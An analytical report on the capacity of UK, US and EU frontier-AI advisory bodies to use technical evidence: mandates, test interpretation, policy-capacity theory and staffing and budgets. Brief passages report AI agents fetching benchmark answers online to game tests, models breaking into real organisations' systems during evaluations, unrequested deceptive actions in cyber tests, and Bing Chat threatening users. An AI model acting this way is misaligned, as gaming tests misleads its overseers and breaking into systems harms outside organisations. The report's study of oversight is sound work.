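# Whether government bodies that advise on frontier AI can use technical evidence

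## The bodies, the evidence they receive, and the difference between commitment and capacity

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Several governments have set up bodies to advise on it. The UK and the US each founded a testing institute in November 2023, and the European Commission created an office in January 2024 and added a panel of outside scientists in June 2026. Ministers often promise to base policy in this field on evidence, but that promise doesn't show whether their advisers can handle the evidence. Their capacity to do so can be partly measured, because the work takes people, money, computing power and access to companies' models and records.

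Suppose a company plans to release a new model next month. It sends an advisory office a 200-page safety report, and a testing team supplies results on how well the model breaks into computer networks. Within three weeks, the minister wants advice on whether the government should warn hospitals and power companies, ask the company to wait, or do nothing.

The office first has to find the relevant evidence, including what the company left out and what other testers already know about similar models. Then it has to judge how far to rely on each piece. It should check the claims its advice depends on, if possible by rerunning some of the tests, which requires access to the model and computers to run it on. Next it has to apply the results to the decision. If the model solved half the tasks, for example, the office has to estimate what an attacker could do to a hospital with old software, because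 the test result doesn't include that estimate. Finally, someone has to explain all this to a minister who has twenty minutes, without leaving out the uncertainty. Good scientists who lack access to the model will get stuck when they try to check the claims. A team that has full access but doesn't understand how ministers decide will probably get stuck at a later step, which is harder to notice from outside.

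### Three kinds of body

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the government's science department, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, in many cases before public release. Its task is to understand the risks of advanced AI and inform governments about them. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding paper for the institute, argued that developers' own safety research follows no common standard, and that only governments can run tests that draw on secret national-security knowledge. As techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, told its members, the institute is not a regulator and intends its evaluations as early warnings, not as judgments that a model is "safe" or "unsafe".

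Its American counterpart is CAISSI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* covers voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assessments of foreign models. The centre tests and advises, but it has no decision-making power either. It also has two jobs that fit poorly with testing. It is industry's main point of contact in government, and it represents the US abroad against regulation that Washington considers burdensome.

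The European Commission's AI Office has enforcement powers. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, it alone supervises the makers of general-purpose models, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for members of the European Parliament. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and apply sanctions. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Because the Office can act on what it learns, misreading the evidence does more harm there than in an institute that only reports. The Office also promotes the development and adoption of AI, according to the European Commission's *European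 AI Office*.

The European Commission appoints the experts on the EU Scientific Panel, who keep their own careers while they serve. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced 60 members with two-year terms. The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities on systemic risks, model classification and evaluation methods. It can also formally alert the Office to a risk, but the Office decides what happens next.

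These mandates also influence which evidence each body looks for. CAISSI's instructions are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples. At its November 2026 meeting, the EU panel scoped work on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. If an AI agent broke out of its test environment, the panel could readily classify the event as loss of control. CAISSI could take it up as a cybersecurity matter, but someone there would have to make that case.

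### Changes of name and remit

The British institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which began work in April 2023. It became the AI Safety Institute around the time of the international summit at Bletchley Park that November. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (January, according to the OECD's policy database) and added AI-enabled cyber threats and hostile uses of AI to its original remit of model safety.

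The US AI Safety Institute began in November 2023 under President Biden's executive order on AI. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that the new centre would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. Testing remained one of its tasks. In September 2026 an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*), and by mid-October the press was calling the centre CAISSI. This second change seems to be mostly in name, since the centre's current task list is almost identical to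 the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The executive branch made both American changes. Without its own statute, the centre has little protection if the next Secretary wants a different one. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### What arrives on the desk, and why it is hard to read

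The simplest form of technical evidence is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, includes a typical example. UK AISI measured a rise in success on apprentice-level cyber tasks from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. Newer models have since surpassed such figures, but the scores are still difficult to interpret.

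A model's score also depends on the test setup, meaning the tools the model could use, the time and computing power it had, and the number of tries. Suppose a model solves a certain task in one try out of five. If testers allow one try, the expected score is 20 per cent. If they allow ten independent tries and count any success, it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The higher figure is more relevant if the minister is concerned about an attacker who can keep trying undetected, and the lower one if the first attempt would set off an alarm.

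A high score can also be misleading. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its experimental agents had exploited weaknesses in their test environment and, by the company's account, fetched benchmark answers from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Unless someone reads the logs, copied answers get the same score as solved problems.

Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. If a model fails a dangerous task twenty times out of twenty, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent by chance alone, the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)²⁰ falls to 0.05. More tries would lower that figure, but they would not rule out the possibility that the testers failed to draw the ability out because they wrote poor instructions, withheld a tool the model needed, or tested a version trained to refuse. Drawing out an ability is called elicitation,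 and it takes skill and money. In November 2024 the AI Security Institute offered outsiders a bounty for new evaluations and for agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. A genuine success therefore shows that the ability exists, while a failure shows only that these testers, with this budget, did not find it. A generalist will tend to read the two as equally informative.

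Results from safeguard tests can also be misread. The same UK release reported that the time the institute's experts needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had grown from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, but that every system tested remained vulnerable. A minister could remember only one of these findings. The 40-fold figure is also based on one team's working time, so it might be quite different for attackers with other methods or more patience.

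Developers' safety reports are usually the most detailed documents these bodies receive, because nobody else has seen as much of the model. But the developer also has a commercial interest in the model, and it chooses the tests, which results to feature, and the level at which a result counts as alarming. A report can therefore be accurate in every line and still mislead through its omissions. Outside evaluation is the obvious remedy, but it requires deciding who counts as independent. The AI Office held a workshop on this question and published the results as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

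Incident reports are valuable because they describe events that no test was designed to produce, but they too come mostly from the companies. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The company attributed these to misconfigured test environments, The Indian Express reported. That is about one case per 47,000 runs, but a model without an internet connection cannot break into anything on the internet. To judge the risk, an adviser needs the rate among runs in which a model could get out, which requires the company's logs or a further answer from the company. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission before they went public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

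Some evidence reaches an office against the company's wishes. The AI Office runs an anonymous channel for engineers, contractors and others with inside knowledge, and a separate route for firms that build products on someone else's model (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). An anonymous report may contain a fact missing from the company's safety report, but the office still has to find out whether it is true.

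Research papers set out their methods, but the models they cover are often out of date by the time the papers appear. Forecasts are meant to address this, but their results depend heavily on the estimated growth rate. The UK release put the doubling time for the length of some cyber tasks that AI can complete unaided at roughly eight months. At that rate, the tasks would be eight times as long after two years. They would be sixteen times as long if the true doubling time is six months, and four times as long if it is twelve. All of these figures assume that the trend holds.

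### Commitment, capacity, use and influence

Discussions of evidence in AI policy tend to run four things together.

A declared commitment is a statement in a law, strategy or charter that decisions will follow the evidence. Capacity is what an organisation *could* do with evidence, given its staff, skills, money, tools, access and procedures. Use is what it does with evidence in a particular decision. Evidence has influence when the decision would have been different without it.

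Examples of commitment without capacity are easy to find. The AI Act required all 27 member states to name authorities by 2 August 2025 to check AI systems on their markets, with powers to request documents and evaluate systems. Marcelin counted eight national contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. The list may lag behind the appointments, and these authorities mostly deal with products other than frontier models. Even so, a country that has not named an authority has nobody responsible for reading the documents.

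UK AISI's December 2025 report shows the institute's capacity to test frontier AI, but not whether any minister used the findings. It drew on two years of testing, which few public bodies could match. Officials said they did not intend it to make policy recommendations, though somebody may well have used it since.

Evidence can be used without visibly influencing policy. In August 2026, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited a UK AISI finding as proof that Britain needs a strong testing organisation, which the government already supported. UK AISI had disclosed that two leading models took deceptive actions nobody had asked for during its cyber tests. The EU panel's work on the recent loss-of-control incidents goes a step further. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests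 for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, so their expertise became part of an official act. Whether it changes a decision about either company depends on the answers and on how the Office assesses them.

The American centre shows that the four do not always follow one another in order. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study Chinese models for propaganda and censorship and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. In August 2026 Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing this part of its evaluations. Khanna opposes the administration and was relying on press reports, but by November the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether.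 Officials can still read results that the public never sees, and in October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, to bring them closer to its decisions on AI. From outside, there appears to be a commitment and some capacity but no use, though use may have increased while the outside evidence of it disappeared.

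Influence doesn't measure quality, either. If the tests support a warning that a minister already planned to give the hospitals, the evidence has had no influence in this sense, but the office has still done its job well. A badly misread benchmark can also have a lot of influence.

Commitment, capacity, use and influence each need a different kind of evidence. Laws, charters and speeches establish only commitment. Researchers can assess capacity by counting staff, budgets and computing power, reading founding rules and access agreements, and examining audits, self-assessments and structured interviews that score an organisation. Evidence of use comes from particular decisions, and can be a briefing that cites a test, minutes of a meeting, a formal question that originated with an expert, or the recollections of the people who drafted the policy. Influence is the hardest to establish because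 it requires a comparison. A trial can provide one by strengthening some agencies but not others and comparing their decisions. For a single decision, the closest substitute is to compare a dated record of what officials intended before they received the finding with what they did afterwards.

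## What theory says capacity consists of, and why it matters for AI policy

Anyone who wants to measure capacity has to decide what to count. Researchers in business, public administration and health policy have each worked out what an organisation needs in order to use knowledge. They were not writing about frontier AI, so the AI examples here are this report's applications of their ideas.

### Absorptive capacity

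In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) ask why some companies benefit from outside research more than others. They define absorptive capacity as the ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the company already knows, because people learn by connecting new facts to old ones. In one study they cite, students who knew Pascal learned LISP, another programming language, much more effectively than beginners did.

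The same should hold for a developer's safety report. An official who has run tests on AI agents will look for the number of attempts and the tools the model could use, while one who hasn't will probably go straight to the headline score. In Cohen and Levinthal's model, a company's own research produces new knowledge and also makes the company better at using other people's. By analogy, UK AISI's testing produces results and also trains its staff to recognise weak tests in other people's reports.

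An organisation's capacity is more than the sum of its employees' capacities, because the people who understand something have to communicate it to the people who can act on it. Many organisations rely on "gatekeepers", people who follow an outside field and translate it for their colleagues. Those colleagues need some background of their own to understand the translation. Gatekeepers work poorly when a field changes quickly and nobody knows which part of the organisation will need new information next. In that case, Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing a fairly broad range of staff to the outside world.

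For example, the reported plan to move three senior CAISI staff to the White House would put gatekeepers next to the people who make decisions. The benefit would depend on how much their new colleagues understand, and the testing centre would lose three experts.

Diverse knowledge also helps a group notice more, as long as its members share enough knowledge to communicate. A testing team recruited entirely from two AI companies would understand the jargon, but it might overlook the same problems those companies do.

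Cohen and Levinthal also describe what they call lockout. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may fail to notice the signs that it should start again. Starting again also gets more expensive, because the company has missed knowledge that would have made later knowledge easier to acquire. A government that closed its AI biology team during a quiet year could likewise miss the signs that it needed the team again, and then find it more expensive to rebuild.

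### The policy capacity matrix

In *Policy Capacity*, Wu, Ramesh and Howlett (2015) define the term as the skills and resources that governments need to perform policy functions. They distinguish analytical capacity (producing and judging knowledge), operational capacity (turning resources into action) and political capacity (winning and keeping support). Each exists at the level of the individual, the organisation and the wider system, which includes other agencies, universities, courts and the public. Combining the three types with the three levels gives nine cells, filled here with examples from AI policy.

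| | Analytical | Operational | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual** | An official can tell a model that lacks an ability from a test that failed to draw it out. | A team leader can finish a set of tests in the three weeks before a release. | An adviser knows what a minister can do with a warning and who will object. |
| **Organisation** | The institute has testers, computers and a usable archive of earlier results. | The institute can hire a specialist quickly and pass findings between teams. | Ministers support the institute when a company complains, and companies trust it with unreleased models. |
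| **System** | Universities and independent laboratories can check a government finding. | The testing institute, the cybersecurity agency and the health ministry know which of them warns hospitals. | The public believes official warnings, and courts uphold lawful demands for company records. |

The matrix helps locate a failure. Suppose UK AISI correctly finds that a new model can break into hospital networks, but three agencies each assume that another has sent the warning. More testers wouldn't help, because the weakness is in operational capacity at the level of the system. CAISI's lack of a founding statute is a weakness in political capacity at the level of the organisation, however good its scientists are.

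### The SPIRIT Action Framework

The SPIRIT Action Framework, unlike the matrix, describes a sequence. Researchers at the Sax Institute, an Australian health research organisation, developed it with outside colleagues and published it in 2015. They drew on earlier models, interviews with policymakers and consultation with experts, according to *Development and validation of SEER (Seeking, Engaging with and Evaluating Research)*.

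The framework begins with a reason to use research. In the original version, summarised in *A modified action framework to develop and evaluate academic-policy engagement interventions*, this is either a policy question that needs research or a new finding that may matter for policy. What happens next depends on capacity. *Organisational capacity and its relationship to research use* (Makkar, Haynes and colleagues, 2018) divides capacity into a culture that values research, staff with the right skills, and tools and systems that support them.

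An organisation with enough capacity can then engage with research. Makkar and colleagues list six actions: searching for research, obtaining it, judging its relevance, judging its quality, generating new research, and working with researchers. An office assessing a new model might generate research by rerunning the developer's cyber test with better tools.

After that comes use, which takes four forms. Use is *instrumental* if a test result directly informs the decision to warn hospitals. It is *conceptual* if officials learn that a low score can reflect poor testing, even if no decision changes that week. *Tactical* use means justifying a decision already made or persuading others to support it. Kanishka Narayan seems to have done this when he cited a UK AISI finding to argue for a testing organisation that his government already backed. Use is *imposed* when a rule requires it, such as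 a procedure under which an official must attach a test report to a file.

### Where the three accounts disagree

AI offices can hire contractors, borrow staff from companies or commission reviews, so it matters how well buying expertise works. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that it works well when an organisation has to combine the new knowledge with its other activities. Much of what an expert needs to know about an organisation's problems and routines is unwritten, and Cohen and Levinthal cite research that found considerable delays before new technical staff were integrated. They think a company needs competent scientists who already know it.

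The SPIRIT researchers give agencies more credit for outside expertise. Agencies score higher on ORACLe, the researchers' interview, if they have access to outside experts and standard ways of commissioning reviews. In Wu, Ramesh and Howlett's scheme, outside expertise is part of the system's analytical capacity, but an office still needs operational skill to manage the contract.

Under SPIRIT, the AI Office adds to its capacity when it pays a laboratory to test a model. Cohen and Levinthal's argument implies that nobody in the Office can check the laboratory's report unless someone there has run such a test. They seem right about judging the report and deciding what it means for policy. Their argument applies less to running a standard benchmark, which requires little knowledge of how the Commission works.

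SPIRIT and Cohen and Levinthal also disagree about what prompts an organisation to look for evidence. In SPIRIT, a need arises and capacity determines how well the organisation responds. Cohen and Levinthal argue that capacity affects whether the organisation notices the need. An office without security experts might have read OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure as being about cheating on a benchmark, and never asked whether other agents could get out of their test environments. If that office requested little evidence, a SPIRIT assessor might blame a lack of demand, when the actual problem was that its staff didn't know what to ask for.

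Politics is another difference. Cohen and Levinthal's model describes companies that seek profit, so it has no counterpart to a minister who understands a finding but has other reasons to ignore it. Wu, Ramesh and Howlett count skill in dealing with such a minister as capacity. In SPIRIT, quoting research to support a decision that has already been made counts as a form of use, so a high score for use doesn't necessarily mean the evidence had any influence.

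### What researchers have tested

Cohen and Levinthal had no direct measure of absorptive capacity, so they tested one of its consequences. If companies need to do their own research to understand other people's, they should spend more on research when useful outside knowledge is plentiful and hard to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that basic science is harder to absorb than applied science, because basic scientists don't write with a company's problems in mind.

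Their data covered 1,719 business units of 318 American firms from 1975 to 1977. Research managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant various sciences were to progress in their industry. In one version of the analysis, each additional point for a basic science was associated with an increase in research spending of about 0.19 per cent of sales, while each additional point for an applied science was associated with a decrease of about 0.08 per cent of sales. Computer science, though an applied field, had an effect similar to that of some basic sciences, perhaps because it was advancing so fast that companies had to work harder to keep up.

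These results fit the theory, but they show only how much companies spent, not whether the companies that spent more understood outside research better. They also apply only loosely to government, where an office's budget is a political decision and profits don't reward good judgment. *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* reports that more than 10,000 publications cited the concept in its first twenty years, which shows that it is popular but not that it has been tested.

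The evidence on SPIRIT comes from settings closer to government, but there is less of it. Makkar and colleagues compared capacity with the use of research in six Australian health agencies and found that the two matched in four. The agency with the highest capacity score made only limited to moderate direct use of research, while the one with the lowest made extensive use of it. Six agencies were too few to calculate a meaningful correlation. The framework's creators described it, in the Sax Institute's summary, only as the beginning of a process of testing causal pathways. The later trial in these agencies, reported in *Increasing the capacity of policy agencies to use research findings*, tested whether a programme of support could strengthen the links. In a revised version of the framework, made for work between universities and governments, the elements need not follow a fixed order.

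The matrix is harder to test because it is mainly a classification. A researcher could test whether governments with stronger analytical capacity make better decisions, but would first need an agreed measure of that capacity. *Mapping scientific research on policy capacity*, a review of the field, found that researchers still define and measure capacity in different ways.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

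How much capacity an AI office needs depends partly on how much proof it must have before it acts. In 2024, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticised it the following February in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. That July, the whole original group and three new co-authors restated their position in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025).

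Both groups think that evidence improves policy, but they differ over the 2024 article's premise that the risks behind "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. The premise has some appeal because a government that bans a type of model over a danger that turns out not to exist gives up real benefits for nothing, and bans can be hard to undo. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further and argued against new rules until people understand how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems.

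Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a skewed sample. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure easily, and many of them have received money from large technology companies. A clean record may be weak evidence of safety when a danger has no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded. If officials wait for the existing evidence to meet a high standard before they act, they will systematically neglect some risks.

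The part about disclosure looks somewhat weaker after July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both published embarrassing accounts of what their agents had done. But the companies still decided which details to include.

Casper and colleagues also cite the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more proof as a way to delay regulation. Five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, which the article did not disclose. It later added a general note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. This is a good reason to read the article carefully, but an author's financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong. The danger proved real in the historical cases, so they can't show how often a demand for more proof is a mistake. That would require counting false alarms as well. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based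 Approach to AI Policy*, Bommasani acknowledged past failures of evidence-based policy in other fields.

The critique's most useful premise is a distinction between *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and *process* rules, which govern how they do it. In food policy, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because registering models, documenting risk assessments and reporting incidents would produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine in place and five partly in place, while the UK had one, its testing institute.

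One objection to these measures is that they would burden developers. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, which is reasonable but doesn't address the cost to smaller ones. Another objection is that the measures would lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that if the new information persuades lawmakers to go further, evidence-based policy has worked as intended. They also expect companies to become more careful once courts and the public can read their records. Their evidence is legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, and a lawsuit against Ford, so the effect on AI developers remains a prediction.

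By mid-2025 the two sides were closer than the word "pitfalls" suggests. Bommasani and colleagues say that policy must help generate evidence, and that disagreement among experts can prompt officials to speed this up. The 2024 article had already called for a registry and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complained that it gave regulators no particular role in either. The two sides still disagree about how far governments may restrict a technology while the evidence is thin.

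### Why the same standard of proof has different effects

The answer depends heavily on who has to meet the standard. Suppose companies release a hundred models, twenty of which could help an amateur attack a hospital, and an office warns about a model only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that the model is dangerous.

An office with access to the models can test them. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and the office's test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The office then issues 22 warnings, 18 about dangerous models and 4 about harmless ones, and misses two dangerous models. The probability that a flagged model is dangerous is therefore 18/22, or about 82 per cent.

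An office without access has to wait for a disclosure or an accident. Until then it knows only that one model in five is dangerous, so it issues no warnings and misses all twenty dangerous models. It could lower its standard for a warning to a 20 per cent chance of danger, but it would then have to warn about all hundred models, and hospitals would soon ignore its warnings.

If the standard rises to 95 per cent, the testing office needs a second positive result. If the errors in the two tests are independent, two positives make the office about 99 per cent sure that a model is dangerous, and it still catches about 16 of the 20 dangerous models. Errors often aren't independent, though. Two tests with the same badly written instructions, for example, will tend to fail together. The testing office needs some extra time to meet the higher standard and misses a few more dangerous models. The waiting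 office can't meet either standard.

Process rules would give the waiting office documents, but these would help only if its staff could interpret them. Suppose the staff read safety reports and flag half of the dangerous models and 40 per cent of the harmless ones. They flag 10 dangerous models and 32 harmless ones, so a flagged model has only a 24 per cent chance of being dangerous, barely above the 20 per cent they started with. This is Cohen and Levinthal's point about prior knowledge, and it leaves the case for disclosure rules incomplete unless somebody outside the office, such as a university or a court, can interpret the reports.

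Casper and colleagues partly allow for this. They write that thresholds based on computing power or development cost may be the only workable substitute until agencies can evaluate models well. These thresholds are crude, but an office can apply them without examining the model. Casper and colleagues mainly defend using them to trigger process rules such as registration, where a false alarm means some paperwork for a company.

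A high standard may also keep a weak office weak. If the office can never meet the standard, it can't point to decisions that its work improved, and ministers have little reason to give it more staff or better access. This would be a public version of lockout, and it would suit any company that wants to avoid regulation. Such a company could call for rigorous proof while opposing the budget the office needs to find it. Cohen and Levinthal's data on companies can't show whether this happens to government offices, so for now it is a conjecture.

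## Staff, money and computing power: what the counts show

A disclosure rule or an access agreement helps an office only if the office has staff who can read the documents and run the tests. Published figures for staff and funding seem to contradict each other. During 2026, officials and journalists variously reported that the EU's AI Office had 36, 71 or more than 140 staff, and that the American centre had $10 million or $15 million a year. Nearly all of these figures are probably right, but they count different things.

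### Which figure counts what

The British figures conflict least. UK AISI said in August 2025 that it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026), puts the technical staff at over 100. The AI Security Institute itself gives the same number and also mentions policy, operations and strategy teams. If the total is still near 250, about two in five of its staff are technical.

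The institute started with £100 million. DSIT's research spending plans (2025) gave it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, "to maintain current operations". A flat sum buys a little less each year as wages rise. In October 2026, HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) lists the same sum in the Budget as delivered. The Treasury did not say over what period the money would be spent. It would raise the institute's budget to £90 million a year if spread over four years, or £120 million a year if spread over two.

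The American centre is much smaller. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, counted 20 to 30 full-time employees, most of them computer scientists, engineers and machine-learning experts.

Sources give three different figures for the centre's budget. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Congress gave the centre $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. The America First Policy Institute adds those three years together to get $30 million since the centre's founding. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, gets $15 million by adding to the annual $10 million half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026.

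The American fiscal year ends on 30 September, so the $15 million was the centre's budget until autumn 2026. The November story by the Associated Press gives the regular allocation of $10 million, which should be all that remains now that the loan period is over. The President requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027, but the November figure suggests that the increase had not reached the centre.

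The choice between $10 million and $15 million for the American budget also explains why two published ratios differ. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put UK AISI's funding at almost six times the American centre's, while the November story put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. At $1.35 to the pound, £60 million is $81 million, which is 8.1 times $10 million and 5.4 times $15 million. The previous year's £66 million is 5.9 times $15 million.

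The July article also puts the British institute's staff at more than three times the American centre's. That looks too low, since the British institute's 250 staff are at least eight times the American centre's 20 to 30. The ratio would fit if the article compared Britain's 100 technical staff with the American centre's entire staff, or if the centre had grown since the America First Policy Institute counted its staff.

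The highest staff figures for the AI Office cover all six of its units, so it is easy to count people whose work isn't relevant here. The Office had more than 125 staff in September 2025. By spring 2026 it had more than 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen gave those numbers in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

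The two units that matter most for frontier AI are one that deals with regulation and compliance and another, A3, that examines how the makers of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Together they employed 71 people when enforcement began in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. A few days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting, gave the number as 37.

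The drop from "over 40" to 36 or 37 could mean that people left, or that Virkkunen counted some people on temporary contracts whom the journalists didn't. Either way, the compliance unit must have about 35 people. About half of the Office's staff work outside these two units, so the headline figure of 140 is roughly twice the number of people supervising frontier AI and almost four times the number examining the most dangerous capabilities.

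Politis reported that the Commission has advertised contract posts and expects about 40 to become available across the two units during 2027. Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described the Office as expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. These are probably the same posts, so it would be a mistake to add the two figures or to count either as people already at work.

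| | Total staff | Technical staff | Budget | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK AISI** | About 250 (the institute, August 2025, in Transformer) | Over 100 (DSIT, July 2026) | £60 million for 2026/27 (DSIT, October 2025), plus £120 million over an unstated period (HM Treasury, October 2026) | No official figure |
| **CAISSI** | 20–30 (America First Policy Institute, 2026) | Most of them (same source) | $10 million a year (FedScoop, July 2026; Associated Press, November 2026), or $15 million with the loan in fiscal 2026 (Institute for Progress) | No official figure |
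| **AI Office** | Over 140 (Virkkunen, 2026, in Pisonero Hernández), of whom 71 in the two supervisory units (Politis, August 2026) | Most of the safety unit, then over 40 people (Virkkunen, same source) | €46.5 million, apparently not an annual sum (Transformer, 2025) | No official figure |

The €46.5 million figure for the AI Office comes from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. Transformer compared it with the £100 million that UK AISI started with, so it is probably also initial funding.

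Figures for smaller institutes are harder to compare. An America First Policy Institute chart lists $36 million for Canada's institute and $39 million for Singapore's, citing documents that the two institutes published in 2024. These are total commitments, so calculating annual budgets would require knowing how many years they cover. The chart also lists over $330 million for Britain and $30 million for the US. The British figure is close to the £240 million that DSIT planned for the four years from April 2026. If the figure comes from that plan, the chart compares planned British spending with past US spending.

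### Computing power, and how far $10 million goes

Giving a model more time and more tries at a test takes more computing power. In July 2026, UK AISI warned that low-budget tests may understate how dangerous a model is in cyberattacks and that the most informative tests may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A body short of computing power is therefore more likely to underestimate a danger than to overestimate it.

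Testing AI models takes far fewer chips than training them. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo arguing for an enlarged American centre, cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced AI chips would be enough for testing. Meta used 16,000 to train one of its Llama models in 2024.

Security is the harder part. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that store its abilities, so the centre has to run the model on its own machines. Foreign governments would like to steal those weights, so the memo proposes a core facility with no connection to outside networks, and warns that it would take a long time to build. Government has little of this kind of computing. The America First Policy Institute reports that the US military command for the Middle East acquired 28 Nvidia H100 chips for classified work in 2025, and that its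 chief data officer said he knew of nothing comparable on the Defense Department's classified networks. The memo sets a minimum of more than four times as many chips.

Companies can also donate computing. The Treasury's October announcement included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from UK AISI, which will receive £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to twice that amount, £200 million, in credits for using their models. The credits will let the lab do much more than its budget alone would allow, but a public laboratory that depends on them has a reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

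The Institute for Progress has published a cost model that gives a rough estimate of how many evaluators the American centre's $10 million would pay for after computing costs. It assumes a salary of $195,200 for every post, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. Benefits, offices and administration bring the full cost of each post to about $350,000. The model adds 10 per cent to the staff bill for other overheads, then adds 10 per cent of that larger sum for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing.

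The total cost is the staff bill × 1.1 × 1.18, or about 1.3 times the staff bill. A budget of $10 million therefore leaves $7.7 million for staff, which pays for 22 posts, and about $0.7 million for computing. The think tank assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, so 19 or 20 of the 22 would be technical. They can't all be evaluators, because the centre also has to deal with industry and represent the US abroad. In the Institute for Progress' plan for a fully funded centre, about 74 per cent of the programme cost goes to building evaluations and standards, running tests and monitoring the field. The same share of this smaller centre's technical staff would be 14 or 15 evaluators.

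Eight per cent for computing may be too little if informative tests are as expensive as UK AISI suggests. Suppose the centre spends more on computing and keeps the other proportions as they are:

| Spending on computing | All posts | Technical staff | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7 million | 22 | 19–20 | 14–15 |
| $3 million | 16–17 | 14–15 | 10–11 |
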